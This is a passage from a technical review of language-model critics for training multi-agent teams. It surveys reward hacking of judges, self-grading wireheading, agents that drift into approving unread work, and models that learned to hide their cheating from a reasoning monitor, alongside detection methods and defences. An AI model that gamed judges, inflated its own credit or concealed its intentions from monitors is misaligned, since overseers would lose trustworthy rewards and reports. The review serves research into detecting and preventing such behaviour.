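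The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing. The four successful attempts then have advantages of +0.02, −0.02, +0.01 and −0.01, and the limit holds. A designer who wants to keep the division can set a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.2, the largest of these advantages would be 0.1.

The verified result and the critic's adjustment can also be normalised separately and then added with fixed weights, as in GDPO, which Qian and colleagues used to train their judge on four different rewards. In the group of four successes, the verified part is zero and the critic's part is ±1.26 and ±0.63, so a weight of 0.2 reduces it to ±0.25 and ±0.13. A final rescaling uses one number for the whole batch, which preserves the balance between groups. With fixed weights, GDPO raised their judge's accuracy over GRPO by 2.3 points on RewardBench and 1.0 point on RM-Bench. The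 weight limits the critic's influence in every group, but the method still stretches the critic's adjustments to the same spread, even when the critic scored the attempts almost equally.

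## When agents learn to please the critic

Testing the critic before training shows how often it misjudges the messages that agents write at that point. Each training update then makes the kinds of messages that scored high more common, including those the critic overrates, so a mistake that was rare in the test can become the normal case.

Suppose a critic overrates one kind of message, which makes up 1% of a planner's output, and judges all other messages correctly. Its accuracy on this planner is 99%. If each update raises the odds of the overrated kind by 10%, such messages make up about half of the planner's output after 48 updates and more than 99% after 100. By then the critic's accuracy on this planner has fallen below 1%, even though the critic has not changed.

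Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed this in judges of single agents in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small language model on mathematics with a judge as its only reward, and tracked 14 known kinds of empty answer that some judges mark as correct. On the model's ordinary answers, the judges they measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99. The model still learned to exploit a judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems.

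A flaw has to come up in training before the model can learn to use it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the starting model writes a given kind of empty answer, $p$, by how often the judge accepts it, the false-positive rate, and by the number of answers per training step, $N$:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

With 256 answers per step, a kind of wrong answer that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3 false rewards per step. In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the kind with the highest exposure to false rewards. The kind with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to exploitation. Of two related judges, models exploited the more accurate one (0.979) in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one (0.933) in one run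 out of three.

None of this happened on easy problems. On hard problems, an empty answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, and group normalisation gives the largest advantage to a lone success.

Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model to write empty answers. Without that step, the model wrote only 19 in 174,760 attempts, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. Agents may therefore take a long time to discover flaws in a critic that only strange behaviour can exploit. A preference for length or a confident tone is easier to discover, because some of an agent's messages are always longer or more confident than others.

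### Ways to game a critic that arise in teams

An agent can claim credit for a teammate's work. For example, a planner might include an idea that any competent solver would have had anyway, and a critic that reads the record in order may credit the planner because the idea appears first in its message. The planner's difference reward would be zero, because the team would have done just as well without its message. No published work yet seems to report a team that learned this behavior from a critic's scores, though few experiments have tested for it.

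Dividing a fixed amount of credit would make such claims spread. Suppose that two agents each deserve 0.4 and that a claim moves 0.1 of credit from the teammate to the agent that makes it. If both make claims, each gets the 0.4 it deserves, but both use part of every message to make these claims. Neither gains by stopping alone, because its credit would drop to 0.3.

Blame shifting is also only an expectation so far. In MAPPA, the coach can avoid blaming a Modeler whose input file is missing. An error message from running code is hard to fake, but any agent can say that the work it received looked unreliable. Untrained agents show little tendency to shift blame. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents took risks together and reported how much of each result was due to them. The agent in the safer position took 43% of the credit for good results and 43% of the blame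 for bad ones, whereas people in that position took 47% and 30%. Only the agent in the riskier position accepted somewhat less blame than credit. Training on blame could strengthen this tendency, but nobody appears to have measured this.

There is better evidence that agents write for the judge. When a critic scores the messages between agents, it may give high scores to messages much longer than a teammate needs. Zhang's survey of language-model teams describes communication padding, in which agents write longer messages to collect partial credit. It reports that researchers have observed this in debate-style systems but gives no rates. In a related case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent that revised itself to satisfy a judge raised its score through wording alone, and its precision at finding defects did not change.

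Agents that score each other can drift into approving everything. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solve a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is that an agent may accept only after reading the other's complete work log. The logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule always requires a rejection. But the feedback after each verdict depends on whether the work was correct, which it was 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rule is told in most episodes that its verdict was wrong.

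With the open model Qwen3.6-27B, both agents ended up accepting unread work in 65.0% of episodes, though never in the first episode. In records from an earlier study of the same game, 98 of 100 agents wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. The habit formed in the agents' memory while their weights stayed fixed, so this is evidence about teams at work, not about training. Training on the same feedback would reward the same habit.

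In SEPO, the two agents also score each other, but one agent's share of the credit comes at the other's expense. An agent that expects the team to succeed therefore has an incentive to score its partner harshly. Whether agents approve of or undercut each other depends on how the scores enter their rewards.

Self-scoring is the best-documented problem, although the evidence comes from single agents. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained models to do a task and grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05. A copy rewarded for measured quality instead reached about 0.20. When the model graded its summaries but the grades did not affect its reward, they still exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55, compared with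 0.92 when they were the reward, so overconfidence explains much of the gap. On arithmetic and on judging film reviews, the excess disappeared when the grades did not affect the reward.

A separate critic removes the direct incentive, but it may still be too similar to the agents. Zhang warns that when a judge comes from the same model family as the agents, the two can drift together until the judge's reward carries no information. The survey finds that existing remedies mostly detect this drift rather than prevent it.

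### What happens to the real result

The clearest experiments train a single model against a judge and measure its real performance separately. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics problems. The judge read the problem and the solution without the correct answer, and the reward came from how strongly it leaned towards "yes" when asked whether the solution was right. These are results on 200 problems that the models had not trained on, before training and after 150 steps:

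| Model in training | Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The average gain in accuracy never exceeded 4 points at any stage for any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. To check whether the training recipe could work, Haosen Wang repeated it with correctness as the reward. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, so the judge caused its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat results may reflect the short recipe. The short recipe can't explain that model's fall to 2% under the weakest judge.

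Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers. By the end of training, the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the 0.5B model's wrong answers, the 3B judge 86% and the 7B judge 47%.

Tasks without a checkable answer show the same split over longer training. For these tasks, the judge usually gets a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and the reward is the share of criteria that the judge says the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from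 its peak within 600 steps. If the training judge were only more generous by a constant amount, the two scores would rise and fall together.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models every 25 training steps whether the agent's answers really met the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

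A stronger judge can still enforce a poor rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in training, reports that on 78.4% of prompts, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. A prompt that defines good teamwork for a critic, like the one in LLM-MCA, has the same weakness, because the critic may perfectly apply a definition that leaves out what matters.

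Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known preference at a time in a judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the preference in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. When the judge favored self-praise, the trained model scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions and 36.1 on a test of health advice, compared with 33.3 and 47.4 when it was trained with a judge without the planted preference. This is the closest measured case to a planner that exaggerates its own contribution.

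On both datasets, the less a favoured feature was associated with good answers early in training, the later the model began to exploit it. On the instructions dataset, the model began to exploit the preference for certain words at step 116 and the preference for self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, good answers were about as likely as bad ones to contain the favoured words but much less likely to contain self-praise.

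In all these experiments the judge set the whole reward, as the critic does in LLM-MCA and in any team without a verifier, so the results apply fairly directly to those systems. When a verifier decides whether the team succeeded and the critic only adjusts each agent's share of the reward, an agent that games the critic can still learn bad habits, but the reward keeps favouring successful runs over failed ones.

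### Signs to watch

The main warning sign is that the critic's score rises while the verified result doesn't. The designer should measure the verified result on tasks outside the training set, with the team working as it will when finished. Haosen Wang's models seemed to improve during training, as the accuracy of their sampled answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. But in the four cases he checked, most of the rise came from the models giving their most likely answer more often, and the quality of that answer barely changed.

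If credits always add up to the verified result, the designer can't find a problem by checking their total and has to look at each agent's share. If one agent's share grows, that agent may have learned to impress the critic, or it may be doing more of the work. The designer can tell which by running the team without that agent. In the example where both agents make claims, the shares don't change, so stable shares don't prove that nothing is wrong.

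Lengthening messages are easy to track and a good reason to read some of the transcripts, but length alone will miss a lot. In one of Haosen Wang's combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were about as long as the others (186 tokens compared with 183) and mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. Falling variety is another sign. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that their model's outputs collapsed into a few template-like forms late in training.

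Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compute how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The value is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In four training runs, its correlation with the frontier models' scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its maximum within 100 steps of theirs, while the training judge's score kept rising. A designer could compute the same quantity for each agent by replacing the rubric with the critic's instructions, but nobody seems to have tried this on a team.

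A language model can also search the training logs for gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads the inputs, outputs and scores from each step and looks for where it begins. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent of this type, without access to the judge, flagged all six runs where gaming had occurred.

### Defences

Including a verified result in the reward is the most reliable protection, as long as the critic's adjustments stay small relative to it after normalisation. When the final result can't be verified, it is sometimes possible to verify parts of the team's behaviour. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) assigns rewards to the parts of a message that share or request information, not to the whole message, so that padding around a useful fact doesn't earn credit.

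Replays can show when a critic that was accurate before training no longer is. The designer periodically replays a sample of the messages that the critic rated highly and measures what share turn out to be worthless. If that share rises from 10% to 30%, 50 messages at each check are enough to detect the change at more than two standard errors, provided each replay gives a clear answer. Noisy replays require more messages.

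Replays can also correct the reward itself. Suppose that a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of messages gets a replay, $c$ is the critic's credit and $m$ is the credit that the replay measures. Pay

$$\tilde c = \begin{cases} c + \dfrac{m - c}{\varepsilon} & \text{if the message gets a replay} \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On average, the agent receives $c + (m - c) = m$, the replay's value, whatever the critic's score $c$. Suppose an agent learns to write messages that the critic scores at 0.8 but that are worth 0.3, and a random fraction $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of messages is replayed. The agent then receives 0.8 nine times out of ten and $0.8 - 0.5/0.1 = -4.2$ once, an average of 0.3, so gaming the critic no longer raises its average reward. The correction adds noise with a standard deviation of $|m - c|\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, which is small when the critic is accurate.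 In this example it is 1.5, which may be far too much for a small team. The average is correct only if the choice of messages to replay does not depend on their content.

Replacing or retraining the critic works for known flaws. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges accepted answers without content up to 80% of the time, and trained a judge that resists such answers without losing accuracy on ordinary tests. But agents may then exploit another flaw. In four runs where Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one kind of empty answer, the models went on to exploit another kind.

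A critic can also learn continuously from the agents' latest runs. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes WebRL, a system that trains its reward model this way, so that the model learns from the behaviour it has to judge. The survey still lists robustness under sustained training as an open problem. The new training data also needs labels, and if they come from the old critic, the new critic will inherit its preferences.

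Stronger judges help but are not an independent standard of truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small judges without a reasoning step ended up with very low scores from a stronger judge. Training against judges that reasoned before their verdict led to less severe gaming, but performance still declined with further training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge meant to expose them, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

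Yang, Guo and colleagues make the critic's criteria harder to exploit by varying them. At each training step, their method drops a random 30–50% of the criteria, the same ones for all attempts at a question so that the attempts stay comparable. Over the last 200 steps, the stronger judge gave training with half the criteria dropped scores 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science than ordinary training. This slowed the gaming but did not stop it, since scores still fell from their peaks, by 16.4 points in science compared with 21.5 in ordinary training.

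For agents that judge one another, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) replaces opinions with predictions. A separate expert model $j$ estimates how likely another agent's answer $A_t$ is, first without and then with sight of the answer $A_s$ from the agent to be rewarded. The reward is the improvement:

$$\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)$$

If seeing $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the agent earns $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The method is designed to make honest answers the best policy, at least compared with small deviations from them. In a team of copies of one model, though, a shared mistake also helps predict the others' answers.

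A final defence is to optimise less, either by stopping training when an independent measure peaks or by reducing the critic's weight over time. Zhang describes how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, a model that directs up to 100 sub-agents. Moonshot gave it side rewards for real speed-ups from parallel work and for sub-agents that finished their tasks, then reduced the weight of both to zero during training. It hasn't published the schedule. The same method suits a language-model critic, because the critic helps most before the team's first successes and its influence otherwise grows as the team improves.

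### What the critic should read

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they send a message. Teammates don't see this reasoning, but a critic that does can often judge better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an agent that found the expected answers in files left over from earlier tests. Its recorded reasoning openly referred to those answers, while its results alone might have looked like skill. The agent also gave itself away by passing a case that no agent could pass honestly, and such cases are worth adding to any team's tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions.

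They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. The model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and continued to cheat, and the monitor lost most of its value. A critic that scores private reasoning would have the same effect on each agent in a team. A planner would learn to write reasoning that sounds careful, and the designer would lose the best way to detect that the planner was gaming the critic. According to OpenAI's September 2026 text on safety cases for frontier training, the company's graders do not see the model's private reasoning.

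The most sensible arrangement is to have a separate monitor read the reasoning and to keep its findings out of the reward. People can instead use the findings to decide when to pause training or fix the critic. Discarding every run that the monitor flags would still select for reasoning that the monitor misses, though more slowly than including the findings in the reward.

A reward that ignores an agent's private text still affects it, because the update applies to everything the agent wrote before the outcome. Luo and colleagues rewarded their two agents' private notes based on whether the next verdict followed the rule, without grading what the notes said. After training, notes that relaxed the rule were less than half as common, and an agent that wrote one broke the rule in the next verdict 9% of the time, down from 72%. The notes may have become less revealing as a side effect.

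The critic can safely read more of what agents can't easily fake, such as tool outputs, files and test results. Agents can more easily fake accounts of their own contributions. The designer can ask agents to leave these accounts out of their messages, or filter them out before the critic reads the record, though a filter may also remove information that a teammate needed.

### Rewarding conduct that the result doesn't show

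The best argument for a critic is that rewarding only results can encourage agents to behave badly. In the game that Luo and colleagues studied, a verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth. The work is right 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it unread earns 1.3. Adding a penalty for accepting wrong work doesn't solve this. If a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, the extra penalty would have to be about 11 points before rejecting unread work became the better choice, and the required penalty grows without limit as the agents' work improves.

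The proposed solution is to reward agents for how they review work. An agent that has received the full log earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log gets 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work was right. Fewer than 200 training interactions cut the share of episodes in which agents approved each other's work without checking it from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in task success. In a version where the log could be sent, the share of verdicts that were acceptances made with the log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the agents had not just learned to reject everything.

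A simple text comparison checked whether the log had arrived, and no language model took part in the reward. This made the reward hard to game, but the method works only for rules that a program can check. It usually takes a reader to judge whether a planner admitted that it was guessing, or whether a report left out a failed test. A critic can reward an honest report even when the guess happened to be right, which a result-only reward cannot do. It can also mark down idle messages in successful runs. Yang, Mallick and colleagues point out that treating every step of a successful run as valid leaves free-riding unpunished. Removing an agent and rerunning the team also exposes free-riding, often more reliably, so the strongest reason to use a critic is to reward honesty. But agents may learn to sound honest without being honest, so the critic needs the logs to check what they say.

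Researchers have also trained single agents on judgments of their conduct. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so an agent can learn to use an early step to set up cheating later. In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA bases each step's reward on its immediate result and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be later. Because the final result doesn't affect the first step's reward, writing easy tests earns no extra reward unless the overseer approves of them.

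The usual objection to MONA is that it limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognise in advance, so an unexpected strategy gets no credit even if it works. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as one message that impresses a critic, and the overseer's approval is another score that agents can learn to exploit.

Applied to a team, MONA would train each agent on the critic's approval of its own message and ignore what happened afterwards. MAPPA instead adds all later scores to each action's reward, so a Data Engineer could be rewarded for preparing data that makes the Modeler's work look good without being good. MONA would remove that incentive, but only if the critic judges each message before seeing what it led to. Otherwise, the later result would still affect the critic's score. Nagpal and colleagues showed their critic the whole run because they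 expected hindsight to improve its judgment. A designer therefore has to weigh better-informed credit against the risk that agents learn to manipulate what the critic sees.

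## Measuring what the critic saves

A language-model critic is worth using if it helps a team reach the same performance with fewer resources than training on the team reward alone, or better performance with the same resources. Most published experiments don't measure this directly because they compare complete methods. When the method with a critic performs better, the cause could be better credit assignment, task knowledge in the critic's prompt, a different learning algorithm, or a baseline that stopped training too early.

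### What a fair comparison needs

The versions of the team being compared should differ only in their reward. They start from the same weights, learn with the same algorithm and settings, and get the same number of attempts. The researcher then switches off the critic and compares the verified team results on tasks outside the training set. The critic's own score is no use for this comparison because agents can learn to game it.

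The comparison needs at least three versions:

| Version | Reward for each agent |
|---|---|
| Team reward | The verified result |
| Common critic score | The average of the critic's scores for all agents |
| Individual critic scores | The critic's score for that agent |

A critic can help a team in two ways. Its scores reflect information about the task, so they can be useful feedback before the team has ever succeeded, and they divide credit among the agents. The common score isolates the first effect by giving every agent the average of the individual scores. If the critic gives the planner 0.3 and the solver 0.6, both receive 0.45. Suppose that the team reaches a success rate of 60% when trained on the team reward, 70% on the common score and 72% on individual scores. Dividing credit accounts for only 2 of the 12 percentage points gained over the team reward, so the designer could get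 most of the benefit by having the critic score the team as a whole.

An easy extra check is to give each agent's score to a different agent, chosen at random. If the team learns just as well, the critic's division of credit among the agents carried no useful information.

Two trainings of the same team with different random seeds give different results, so one training of each version is rarely enough. If $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $d$ is the true gap between two versions, the gap equals two standard errors when each version has

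$$n = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

trainings. In the experiments with replays described below, $s$ was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. At 0.9, a gap of 2 points takes two trainings per version, and a gap of 1 point takes seven.

A single final score also doesn't show when the team learned. A critic may bring the first successes forward without changing the team's final level, or it may speed up early learning and then do harm through its errors. A learning curve for each version separates these cases, provided that the horizontal axis shows the full cost. The researcher should report environment steps, tokens written by the agents, critic calls and the tokens they use, and any replays separately, because their prices differ so much.

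### LLM-MCA in simulated games

Nagpal and colleagues trained each method five times on every task. They measured the return that the agents collected from the game itself, so the critic's scores don't enter the results. Besides MAPPO and QMIX, they compared their two methods with LICA, a policy-gradient method from 2020 that leaves the division of credit to its value network. These are the average returns:

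| Game | LLM-MCA | LLM-TACA | MAPPO | QMIX | LICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 195.0 | 210.0 | 175.0 | 175.0 | 169.0 |
| Spaceworld | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Foraging (7 tasks) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Warehouse (3 tasks) | 13.3 | 24.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the warehouse, LLM-MCA collected about 7 times as much as MAPPO, and LLM-TACA about 13 times as much. The 95% intervals are far from overlapping, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In Spaceworld, both methods reached the maximum of 10 in all five trainings, while the baselines either learned the task or failed completely.

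The lead is smaller elsewhere. In Foraging, where the top score is 1, MAPPO already reaches 0.85. QMIX beat LLM-MCA on both tasks where agents see only two cells around them, 1.00 to 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.85, but its scores fell sharply on the largest grids.

In the climbing game, two agents each choose an action 25 times and share the payoff. In the original 1998 version, the best pair of actions gives 11, but the agents are penalized if only one of them attempts it, and a safer pair gives 7. If Nagpal and colleagues kept those payoffs, a perfect team would score 275. MAPPO scored exactly 175 (25 × 7) with no spread, so its agents must have settled on the safer pair every time. LLM-TACA got about a third of the way from 175 to a perfect score and LLM-MCA about a fifth, though LLM-MCA's interval of ±33.5 includes 175. LICA finished only 6 points behind MAPPO and QMIX, although Nagpal and colleagues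 write that it completely fails in this game while the others score highly.

The main confound is the prompt, which Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge gives their approach an immediate advantage over the baselines. A researcher could give MAPPO much of the same knowledge with a few lines of code that reward a robot for reaching a requested shelf, and this would be the natural comparison for the critic. Without that comparison, or one with a version of the critic that gives every robot the same score, the experiment can't separate the benefit of early feedback from the benefit of assigning credit to individual robots.

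The learning algorithms differ too. Agents in LLM-MCA and LLM-TACA learn by double DQN, and MAPPO's agents learn by PPO. The comparison doesn't include double DQN agents that learn from the plain team reward, so we can't tell how much of the warehouse gap comes from double DQN. It is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, since QMIX also learns to predict the value of actions and did far worse than MAPPO there.

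Nagpal and colleagues also don't report the number of training steps or critic calls, so it is unclear how long each method trained. The returns were measured after training, so they can't show whether a critic reduces the experience a team needs, which is the saving most expected from it. The table would look the same whether MAPPO trained too briefly or the critic improved what the agents can eventually learn. The paper cites a 2021 benchmark study by Papoudakis and colleagues for the foraging and warehouse games, and comparing MAPPO's scores in the two papers would be a quick way to check whether the baseline got a fair amount of training.

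All of these results use one critic, Gemma-7B. Nagpal and colleagues mention rudimentary tests in which most popular models gave similar results, and they expect the method to improve as models do. If the critic mostly supplies knowledge of simple rules, a stronger model may add little in games like these.

### LCA and the point where the curves stop

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* reports learning curves for two grid worlds and a physics game, with three seeds for each method. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to unlock a door and reach a target. In Victim-Rubble, one agent heals victims and the other clears the rubble that blocks the way to one of the victims. In Pistonball, five pistons push a ball from right to left. The agents learned with IPPO, the variant of PPO in which each agent's value network sees only that agent's observations.

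The researchers tried GPT-4o, a quantised Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B as critics, with one question per pair of observations:

| Game | Training steps | Questions to the critic | Result with each critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Switch | 250,000 | 4,400 | GPT-4o reached the best return, 70B learned slowly, 8B failed |
| Victim-Rubble | 210,000 | 4,000 | All three reached the best return |
| Pistonball | 18,000 | 1,000 | 70B and 8B reached the best return, GPT-4o was slower |

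The strongest model was not always the best critic. GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics of Pistonball, where the 8B model did well. In Two-Switch, the 8B model's rankings were too noisy to train a useful policy. Asking a second question about each pair raised the 70B model to the best return in that task. A designer therefore has to test a critic on the task rather than rely on its general reputation.

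The baselines were MAPPO with the team reward, MAPPO with hand-written individual rewards added (except in Pistonball, which has no simple ones), QMIX and VDN. Within the plotted training period, they learned much more slowly than the agents with a good critic. The researchers write that QMIX and VDN "learn much faster after a few hundred thousand training steps", which is beyond LCA's training time in every game. The evidence therefore supports a faster start but not the broader claim of higher returns, because a baseline that succeeds at 500,000 steps looks like a failure on a curve that ends at 250,000.

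The vertical axis is also a problem because it shows the hand-written individual rewards plus the team reward, so a curve can rise because agents collect more bonuses for intermediate steps. This matters little for teams that reached the best possible return, since they must have completed the task, but it makes partial successes harder to compare. The agents did well on bonuses they hadn't trained on, which counts in favour of LCA.

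As a control, the researchers wrote a simple rule for ranking observations, put its rankings through the same procedure as the critic's, and trained agents on the result. In Two-Switch, these agents did about as well as those trained with GPT-4o. In Victim-Rubble they were slightly slower, because the rule made the rubble-clearing agent pass harmless pieces that it would have been quicker to remove on the way. In games like these, the critic mainly saves a person the trouble of writing the rule. That could help a lot in a task where nobody knows how to write such a rule, but none of the three games is like that.

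LCA and its main baseline use similar learning algorithms, since Yu and colleagues found little difference between the two variants of PPO on StarCraft. Here too, there is no comparison with a version that gives all agents a common score. The researchers argue that a critic has trouble ranking states of the whole team when one agent helps and another hinders, so the shared reward carries little information. This is plausible, and they could test it by having the same critic rank the same pairs from the team's point of view.

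### Credit in teams of language models

Li, Tian and colleagues kept more of the experiment fixed. Their Thinker and Solver train on the same 7,500 mathematics problems with the same verifier and the same optimiser, and the comparison changes how the verified result becomes each agent's reward. With GRPO as the optimiser, CCPO, which pays the Thinker for improving on what the Solver achieves alone, beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models:

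| Model used for both agents | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3 4B (base) | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

Training matters far more than credit assignment in some of these rows. Training with the shared reward raised the Qwen3 team by 31.6 points, and better credit assignment added another 1.4. Each figure comes from a single training run. If runs for these teams vary by 0.4 to 0.9 points, as in the experiments with replays, two single results would differ by about 0.6 to 1.3 points by chance. The gains of 1.0 to 2.2 points are therefore not convincing individually, although all four being positive is some evidence of a real effect.

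The picture is weaker on the four other test sets and with a second optimiser, GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits each update for a whole message instead of token by token. Li, Tian and colleagues tested three teams under GSPO: one built on Qwen2.5 1.5B, one on Olmo 3 7B and one that mixes the two models. SEPO, in which the agents' judgments of each other adjust the verifier's reward, appears only in these tests. The published percentages imply sets of 500, 30, 40, 385 and 272 problems, so it is possible to convert every result into problems solved and add them up:

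| Compared with the shared reward | Results higher | Lower | Equal | Net change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO with GRPO | 13 | 5 | 0 | +54 of 4,848 |
| CCPO with GSPO | 7 | 5 | 3 | +8 of 3,681 |
| SEPO with GSPO | 6 | 3 | 6 | +2 of 3,681 |

The GSPO results don't support the claim by Li, Tian and colleagues that both methods outperform the shared reward, with consistent gains across most settings. SEPO solved two more problems than the shared reward out of more than 3,600, and CCPO solved 13 fewer on MATH500 with the Olmo team. Some of the large percentage swings come from tiny test sets. SEPO's 10-point gain for the mixed team on AMC23, an American school contest, is a difference of four problems.

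The choice of optimiser affected the results more than the choice of credit scheme. With the shared reward, the Qwen2.5 1.5B team solved 13 of the 40 AMC23 problems before training, 8 after training with GRPO and 17 after training with GSPO. A researcher who changed the optimiser and the credit scheme together could easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

The versions also use different amounts of compute. With four attempts per problem, the shared reward needs four messages from the Thinker and four from the Solver. CCPO adds four answers that the Solver writes alone, for a total of 12 messages instead of 8. A matched comparison would give the shared-reward team six attempts per problem, which would make its updates less noisy. Li, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't matched for compute and that readers should interpret small differences cautiously.

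None of these versions has a separate critic. Of the methods that do, MAPPA has no shared-reward version to compare with. CollabUIAgents comes closest to the right comparison, and it beats preference training without a critic by a small margin.

### Replay as the competitor

Replays are also an alternative to any critic that judges language-model teams, because they can supply credit during training as well as test it. Chen and colleagues used C3 this way to train their Reasoner and Actor, starting from Qwen3-4B. They compared it with MAPPO, whose value network was a small pretrained text encoder, and with MAGRPO, a team version of GRPO that gives every message in a run the same normalised score. All three methods started from the same weights and had the same budget of eight completed runs per problem.

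This design is close to the fair comparison described above. Over five training runs per method, with messages limited to 512 tokens, C3's team solved 82.8% of MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. The gain over MAGRPO was 8.28 points (95% interval 7.48 to 9.08). On the three other test sets, the differences ranged from 0.09 to 2.67 points and were not statistically significant. The teams already scored above 92% on two of those sets, and the third has only 30 problems.

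The claim that C3 uses 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO comes from a different experiment, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per message and one training per method:

| Method | MATH500, limit of 512 | MATH500, limit of 2,048 | Training tokens, limit of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 88.5% | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 191.9 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 1.9% | 213.6 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120.0 million |

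With the long answer limit, C3 led MAPPO by 0.6 points on MATH500 and by about 1.1 points on average across four test sets. The untrained team scored 88.5% with the long limit, more than any trained team scored with the short one. The two columns use different sampling methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of what the teams learned under the short limit was how to finish within 512 tokens. C3 taught them this better than the other methods did. It is less certain whether exact credit helps as much with harder reasoning.

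MAGRPO scored 1.9% because it collapsed late in training, when its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. An earlier copy of the same team had scored 89.0%. MAPPO, which uses a value network, finished 5 points behind MAGRPO under the short limit but stayed stable under the long one. Each method was trained only once, so this is only a hint that the stability from a value network may be worth the extra resources it needs.

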